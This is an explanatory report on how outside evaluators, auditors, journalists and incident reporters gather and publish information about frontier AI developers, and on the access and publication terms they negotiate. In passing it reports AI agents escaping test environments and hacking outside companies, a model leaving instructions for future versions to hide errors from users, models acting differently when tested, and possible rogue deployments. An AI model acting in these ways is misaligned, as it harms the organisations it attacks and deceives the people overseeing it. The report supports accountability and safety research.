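# Third-party evaluators and incident reporters as sources of information on AI developers

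## Who reports on AI developers from outside, and to whom?

Third-party evaluators and incident reporters are people and organisations outside an AI developer who give the public and governments information about it. The developers here are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. An external evaluator tests a developer's models or examines its records and reports what it finds. An incident reporter documents an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something its developer or user had not authorised. The reporter may be a victim, a journalist, an employee, a researcher, a database editor or the developer itself.

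Most information about AI developers originates inside the companies. A developer tests a model, and often has its own staff use it, before anyone outside can, and the logs and test results from that period are private. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, originated in this private phase. Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox* reports that the intrusion happened while OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, noted that consumers, businesses and governments have to trust what the companies write about their own safety tests. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most knowledge of frontier AI safety is also inside the companies that build the models.

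Even an evaluator with access to a model needs the developer's help to interpret the results. When the US nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's own answers to a checklist for its confidence that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### The kinds of source

Most external evaluators are small nonprofits. Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral body should develop safety tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on a computer with little supervision, and assesses whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic,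 Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. This access lets an evaluator learn how an unreleased model behaves in tests and something of how the company monitors its agents, but only if the company invites it in. METR lists 22 assessments since March 2023, 19 of them marked as partnerships with a developer. The three done without company involvement all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

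Commercial evaluators sell testing or build a business around it. Vals AI's *About Vals* describes benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that measure whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. Such a firm is well placed to know how models perform at paid work, but has less reason to study whether a developer has its own agents under control. By contrast, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators. These are external evaluators with access to a developer's internal systems and people.

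Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers let both examine models before release. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 this way but could not check the final configuration of its safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a commentary, concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That conclusion is fair for the final safeguards, but it does not hold for everything UK AISI tested.

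Auditors, the least developed of these groups, check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work out what audits of AI companies should look like. He told Kahn that AVERI did not want to conduct the audits itself. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an Illinois law will require large developers to commission compliance audits from 2028. For now, the closest thing to an audit is a review such as the one METR did in March 2026 of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In such a review, the reviewer can judge whether the evidence the developer supplies supports its written argument.

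Incident databases collect cases that others have made public. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) covers agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of controlled test environments and hacked outside companies. The entry relies on press coverage, and software wrote its summary. It is useful for finding out that an event happened and that others resemble it, but it is a poor source on how the event happened.

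Journalists can ask questions that no evaluation agreement covers, and they can report when a company declines to answer. For *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Mint columnist asked the leading labs how many people they employ on safety. They declined to say, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai counted 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies called the estimate too low but again gave no figures. The columnist admits that the count is rough, and job titles are a weak guide to what people do. Even so, the count gave the public an estimate that the companies had not provided.

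An affected organisation can report what happened on its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had carried out thousands of actions inside part of its infrastructure, and only later linked the intrusion to an OpenAI model. Hugging Face could tell from its own systems what the intruder did there, but not what OpenAI had instructed the models to do or what the models had written in their chain of thought.

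Employees have the closest access to a developer's private records. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes an open statement by Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, that models now notice so much about their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe no one is watching. An outsider would struggle to make that judgement with authority. Employees also have the most to lose. CNBC (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and nobody outside the company has the evidence to settle it.

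### The size of the sector in 2026

External evaluation of AI developers drew little attention until the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to host embedded evaluators. In late September, the heads of several large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator. California's governor signed two laws on evaluators the same month, one setting standards and one creating a registry, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

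Funding had begun to arrive somewhat earlier. METR's *Updates* reported on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Commitments may be paid out over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the growth is large even so. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had announced in October of that year that METR's share of funding for a joint project with the research organisation RAND was about $17 million. Vals AI closed a $40 million funding round in August 2026. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January, towards a goal of $13 million to fund 14 staff and two years of work. The three organisations' 2026 announcements total roughly $119 million, which combines donations with investors' money and excludes government institutes and large firms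 such as Accenture.

| Organisation | Type | Funding announced in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | nonprofit evaluator | about $71 million in commitments over six months | fewer than 50 full-time |
| Vals AI | commercial evaluator | $40 million | about 30, up from 8 this year |
| AVERI | nonprofit institute for audit policy | $7.5 million | 14 in its two-year budget |

METR had 20 employees in early 2024 and has perhaps doubled in size since, while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Kevin Werbach, who directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the ecosystem is "not robust enough right now".

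### Evaluation, audit and investigation

Journalists use these words loosely, and people in the field often do too. The clearest difference between them is the question each kind of work is meant to answer.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under particular conditions. The evaluator gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, looking for a capability such as hacking or for unwanted behaviour such as lying. Some people also use the word for an assessment of a company's safety procedures. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that a model's test results are informative beyond the settings of the test.

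Auditors check whether a developer's claims are true, or whether its practices meet a standard. Brundage compares this to an independent laboratory testing a vacuum cleaner's battery against safety rules. AVERI's launch paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 involves some third-party testing with limited access, much like the external evaluations that companies commission today, and Level 4 would give enough assurance to support an international treaty. An auditor may correctly find that a company follows its own safety policy exactly, while an evaluator correctly finds that the company's model is dangerous.

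Incident investigators try to establish what happened in one case and why. They need records from the time, including logs, the models' chain of thought and the instructions that staff gave. On 28 July 2026, METR published a list of the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might require. Within weeks, two METR employees and a contractor were examining OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's agreement. In the United States, outside investigators can currently get such access only if the developer agrees. In a piece that Common Dreams covered, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. They call for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony.

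### Four routes to a reader

Outsiders' findings can reach the public or a government through a system card, an evaluator's own report, a confidential submission or a public incident record. The route determines who can alter the content.

A system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, often mentions outside evaluations, though NPR found that details of how evaluators reached their results can be scant. The developer writes the card, so it chooses which findings to include and how to word them. It can also release a model without a card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

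An evaluator that publishes its own report controls the wording but faces limits on the evidence it can include. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR first gave each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but according to METR (2026) they had no editorial control (the power to approve, change or block what an evaluator publishes). METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was redacted before publication. Evaluators' own reports can also include facts that a developer has little reason to advertise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had access to OpenAI's Astra model for four business days before release, although the evaluators' own voluntary standard suggests that at least 20 are often necessary.

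Confidential submissions go to a government and may never be published. For example, Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement. The sender decides what to include, unless the recipient has legal power to demand more, and the recipient decides what to release. Because the public cannot read a confidential submission, it cannot judge how complete the account is. Legislators can also request information. According to IAPP (2026), the privacy professionals' association, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack with a deadline of 1 October, and the letter became public because the news site Axios obtained it.

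Whoever runs a public incident database controls its records. Editors or software choose the cases, write the summaries and assign the categories. A developer cannot rewrite an entry in the OECD's monitor, but it can influence the press statements and news stories the entry is based on, and an error in those stories will probably be repeated in the entry. The OECD warns that the monitor's information does not represent its official views.

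Reports of the Hugging Face attack came through most of these channels, which may make it look better documented than it is. Several accounts that all draw on OpenAI's records amount to a single source.

### Three questions to put to any account

A careful outside source can be right about everything it sees and still leave out what matters most, because it sees only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had its own servers, METR had records from OpenAI, and a database editor had newspapers.

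Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the cases on record differ systematically from the cases that occurred. The July attack is public because the organisation it hit noticed it and chose to disclose it. An incident would be much less likely to become public if the agent misbehaved only inside its developer's network or broke into a company with poor logs. Evaluations are subject to the same bias, since readers of a list made up mostly of partnerships learn most about the developers that agree to them.

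An explanation of an incident may identify only the local failure, which is the immediate fault, such as one misconfigured test environment. It may also identify a systemic cause, which is a condition in training, organisation, incentives or industry practice that makes many such faults likely. Repairing the test environment would not remove a systemic cause. For similar reasons, Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, recommend in their guidelines that audits examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology. When an OECD entry lists escapes by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the resemblance suggests that the two companies may have something in common, but the entry does not explain why either escape happened.

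METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises assessors who study a developer's internal incidents to ask whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, meaning worse departures from what people intended. If a developer trains a model until the visible misbehaviour stops, it will record fewer incidents even if the cause remains.

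## How much of a developer's work can an outside evaluator see?

When a developer trains a model until its visible misbehaviour stops, the evidence of what happened is in the training records, which few outsiders have seen. The claims an evaluator can establish depend on which of the developer's systems, records and people it has access to. There are roughly eight levels of access, and each supports some claims but not others.

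| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a released model | The public version gives dangerous advice in response to certain prompts | The model lacks a dangerous ability that its safeguards may be hiding |
| A pre-release model | The tested version can complete a particular hacking task | The version that the public gets will behave the same way |
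| A model with safeguards switched off | The model has an ability that its filters normally block | The filters will stop a determined user |
| Raw chains of thought | The model wrote about cheating before it cheated on a test | The model never cheats without writing about it |
| Internal usage and monitoring records | The company's monitors flagged ten attempted break-ins in a month | No agent attempted a break-in that the monitors missed |
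| Training data and checkpoints (saved stages of training) | Training rewarded a behaviour, which then became more common | Managers knew about the behaviour and accepted the risk |
| Staff interviews | An engineer warned about a test environment before it failed | No other employee would tell a different story |
| Standing employee-level access | Staff follow the company's safety procedures in ordinary weeks | Nothing important is in the records that the evaluators had no time to read |

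Anyone with an account can query a released model. Outsiders can also retrain a model that they can download, such as DeepSeek's or Qwen's, and remove its safeguards on their own computers. They still learn little about how the company trained the model or uses it internally.

Before release, an evaluator depends on the developer to provide the right version of the model and enough freedom to experiment with it. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's warning that it could not reliably judge the risks of the launched model without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Fine-tuning matters because a model that fails at a task may need only a little of it to succeed.

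An evaluator may also use its access to answer a narrow question. METR assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR stated that its summary did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals and limits.

Safeguards can hide an ability from evaluators as well as from users, so evaluators sometimes test without them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that when the two companies tested each other's public models in 2025, both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. A model tested this way can behave very differently from the one customers use, which has more protections. Tom's Guide reports OpenAI's finding that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure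 fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. The lower figure applies to ChatGPT users, but the higher one is a better guide to the danger from agents that OpenAI runs internally without that setup.

Raw chains of thought can show whether a model suspected it was being tested. Users often get only a summary of this text, which may omit the passage an evaluator needs. A chain of thought that mentions no plan to cheat is weaker evidence than one that does, since a model may act on reasoning it never writes down.

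### Why the finished model is not enough

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them.

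Training records can reveal behaviour that an evaluator might not find by querying only the released model. OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator with a series of checkpoints could look for when such behaviour appeared. If the evaluator also had the rewards, it could check whether training had encouraged the behaviour.

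Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that its developers use to align and control it or its successors:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. Checking this requires training data, rewards and checkpoints.
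- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion. Here an evaluator needs the model itself and freedom to design its own tests.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally. The evidence for this is in usage and monitoring records.
- Anyone monitoring the model would detect subversive reasoning. An evaluator would need raw chains of thought and access to the monitoring system.

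The claim about internal use is probably the hardest to verify. A single attempt would disprove it, and that attempt could be anywhere in a very large set of records. An evaluator that sees only a sample can estimate how common such attempts are but cannot rule them out.

Documents and written answers from staff help an evaluator interpret all this material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. With these, METR could test the report's reasoning against some private evidence. However, an evaluator can only send questions about things it already suspects, whereas an employee in conversation can bring up a problem the evaluator had not thought of. In NPR's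 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots."

An investigator who visits for a few days, as METR's did after the Hugging Face attack, mostly sees what people have prepared or kept. An evaluator with standing access, a desk and a company laptop can watch staff make ordinary decisions. The limit is then how much the evaluator can read.

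### The AI Assurance Levels

AVERI's launch paper, by Brundage and his co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much confidence a reader can place in its findings. An auditor with deeper access to non-public information has to rely less on the company's own claims.

AAL-1 is the level closest to today's commissioned testing. The auditor examines particular systems over a limited period and relies heavily on what the company provides, so the result deserves limited confidence. AAL-2 requires more access to internal information, so the auditor can reach firmer conclusions about how the organisation works. AAL-3 requires more access still, and the auditor independently confirms more of the company's account. AAL-4, the level meant for treaties, requires continuous verification that holds up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

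The paper treats AAL-1 as the minimum for any frontier developer and urges the few leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The higher levels require technical methods that auditors do not yet have.

These audits cover the organisation as well as its models, whereas OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. Brundage and his co-authors include internal use of AI systems, information security and the way a company makes safety decisions, all of which can affect how dangerous a given model is. Even a thorough and accurate test of what a model can do does not show whether a thief could copy it, whether the company's own agents run unmonitored, or whether managers would delay a release after a bad result.

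### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Of the 2026 agreements, METR's with Anthropic gives the widest access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders study the material and publish evidence and conclusions.

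Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may matter as much as the access to systems, because staff know about records that outsiders often don't know exist.

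CNA reports that METR cannot see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to a shorter Reuters report, also at CNA, Anthropic may redact much the same categories from METR's publications. Redaction limits what the public learns, while an access limit also affects what METR can conclude. An evaluator who cannot see the architecture, or network design, might struggle to judge whether a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

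METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limits of its work in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

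Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators. Those at the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio works on these terms and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest tier. Anthropic describes its other partnerships as early-stage, including the one with Accenture, which Anthropic pays.

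Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks this comparison works against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks get teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about capacity is sound. The team has to read internal reviews, incident reports and training documents while designing its own tests, so it will leave some things unread. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

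### OpenAI's four agreements

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on need: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and discussions with staff. Each assessor gets a selection of these for a defined question.

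| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models, periods and questions, over four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | The selected run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, over six weeks |
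| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed published terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI on the four claims about subversion. According to UA.News, they will be able to examine relevant code and data, query intermediate checkpoints, and read the results of training runs along with the available reasoning and rewards. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

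Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and whether subversive reasoning is detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may then explain how the removal affects that conclusion. The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. According to terms that Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reproduces in his newsletter thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. An employee's account of a missed warning might therefore reach the public only as a note that Apollo asked for confirmation and did not get it.

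METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding actions that score well. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records from this run, and can choose what to investigate within it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its post that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the work.

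**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). The work will start in early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, will see raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

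Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap for the public, because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

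Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs, diagnose unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. It will publish findings as the collaboration progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". This work may well make the models safer, but it is a different job from telling the public whether they are safe.

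### The September pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies promised that month to give these evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

The November agreements fall short of that standard. Transluce, one of OpenAI's partners, acknowledges that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo can speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest candidates. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo must also route any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI. Von Arx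 told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the staff messaging system.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can give each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the objection. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in dispute with OpenAI, so his account needs some caution, but it is consistent with the agreements that followed.

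OpenAI gives several reasons for the limits. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak with more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. In its post, OpenAI also says its protocols balance deep access with security, confidentiality and oversight.

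Security and confidentiality are real reasons to limit access, since an outsider with training code and checkpoints could leak valuable secrets. The lack of standards is a weaker reason. Anthropic also acknowledges, according to Tom's Guide, that standards for evaluators' access are unsettled, but it gave METR wider access a month earlier. One advantage of OpenAI's narrow scopes is that a small team has a better chance of answering a defined question. Apollo's access to checkpoints and rewards could produce stronger evidence about training than a wider but shallower review.

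The larger omission, as Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such checks are central to what Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to do. The closest planned work is a second assessment by Transluce, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI says it intends to provide information for that assessment about how test results inform decisions to release a model, but the two sides have not finalised the details.

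## Who pays evaluators and decides what they may publish?

Developers and evaluators negotiate payment and publication terms separately for each agreement. The developer usually has more leverage because it can pick another evaluator or do without one. NPR found that evaluators work without uniform rules, have a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest.

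A developer can influence an evaluator by choosing it, paying it, setting the scope of its work, deciding whether to invite it back, redacting its report, approving the text, and hiring its staff. Any of these can bias a report even if every sentence in it is true, because a missing test, finding or comparison can make the developer look safer than it is.

### How each kind of influence works

Some competent evaluators are stricter than others, so a developer that picks lenient ones will get milder reports, even if each evaluator writes what it believes. This can happen without intent, since the developer's staff may prefer people whose methods they find sensible. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes third-party assessment as a complement to the companies' internal assessments, for use "where appropriate", and in practice the company decides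 when that is.

Payment affects close judgments, and AI evaluation involves many of them. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator set the task up badly. An odd action may be attempted sabotage or a clumsy mistake. An evaluator that gets much of its income from one client has a reason to choose the interpretation that favors that client each time, and it can defend each choice individually.

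The scope of an evaluation limits what the evaluator can find. OpenAI's November agreements, for example, mostly restrict assessors to particular models or a single training run. If a team honestly reports that it found no sabotage in the models it examined, readers can easily mistake this for a statement about the whole company.

The need for future access can influence even an evaluator that takes no money from developers, without any developer making a threat. An evaluator shut out of the leading companies has less to study and less to show its donors. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators have very privileged access but know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return.

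A right to approve a report gives a developer more control than a right to redact it. A developer that redacts removes particular facts, which may leave a general statement without the example that would have made readers take it seriously. A developer with a right of approval can bargain over everything, including the emphasis and the conclusions. Approval also affects the first draft, because evaluators who expect an objection to a sentence may never write it, leaving no deletion for anyone to point to later.

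AI developers are likely future employers for people who test AI models, and an evaluator who hopes to join a company may be reluctant to embarrass it. Evaluators who used to work for a developer have the advantage of knowing where to look for problems, but they may also have friends there, own shares in the company or hold a grievance against it.

Readers can check some of these influences more easily than others. An evaluator can publish its contract and sources of income, but it may not know how much the hope of being invited back affected its judgement.

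### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR described such pressures with unusual candor in the notes to its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, a pilot with four developers. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to ask their permission, and then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

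Any company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company before that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn. Readers would have seen a report on the remaining companies, with no sign that another had left.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction in the report only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective. It did not mention the redaction of several interesting details that supported its key claims. METR's assurance that the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions can therefore be accurate even though the public got a blander report than METR could have written.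 Anonymising also means that readers may learn that one of four companies had a problem without learning which one, so no particular company has to answer for it.

METR says it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

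Dropping weak claims is good practice, but it is unclear whether METR would have been as quick to drop a weak claim that was favorable to a company. Avoiding comparisons between companies seems the more serious concession, because a regulator with limited staff wants to know which company to examine first. But a company that expected to rank last might not have joined, and METR would have had less to report about anyone.

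METR stands by its conclusions. It found that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The terms did not prevent this finding, which was unwelcome to the companies, but they probably made the report less specific. METR itself says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. One reader commented below METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

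A similar concern affected METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. According to Reuters, the investigators also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions. An evaluator may thus soften a report to protect future investigations as well as its own income or access.

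### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

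The companies feared that evaluators embedded in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees observe the embedded teams. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at a competitor at the same time. But an engineer will probably speak less freely about a missed warning when a company observer is present, and a ban on simultaneous work would divide a small pool of evaluators between companies and make comparisons harder.

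A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. For example, a new training method may be both a commercial secret and the reason a model learned to hide its mistakes. No wording about "confidential information" avoids this problem, so it matters who decides disputed cases.

Both companies objected to the description of their position. Anthropic said it was inaccurate to describe all of its discussions as seeking significant control. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full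 text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

These replies contradict the Reuters account less than they appear to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the *full text*, but a company that decides what counts as confidential can still remove a good deal. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The Reuters sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks, so the exact demands of 5 October remain uncertain.

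The later agreements with METR and Transluce were closer to the September promises, though evaluators at Anthropic's lowest tier still need its approval to publish. This probation is arguably sensible, because a new firm might misread its results or accidentally leak a secret. But Anthropic also decides which firms have earned its trust, and a firm that argues over every deletion may not earn it.

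### Anthropic's payment of Accenture

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, on 18 September 2026. Its Faculty staff will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, assess alignment and carry out red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

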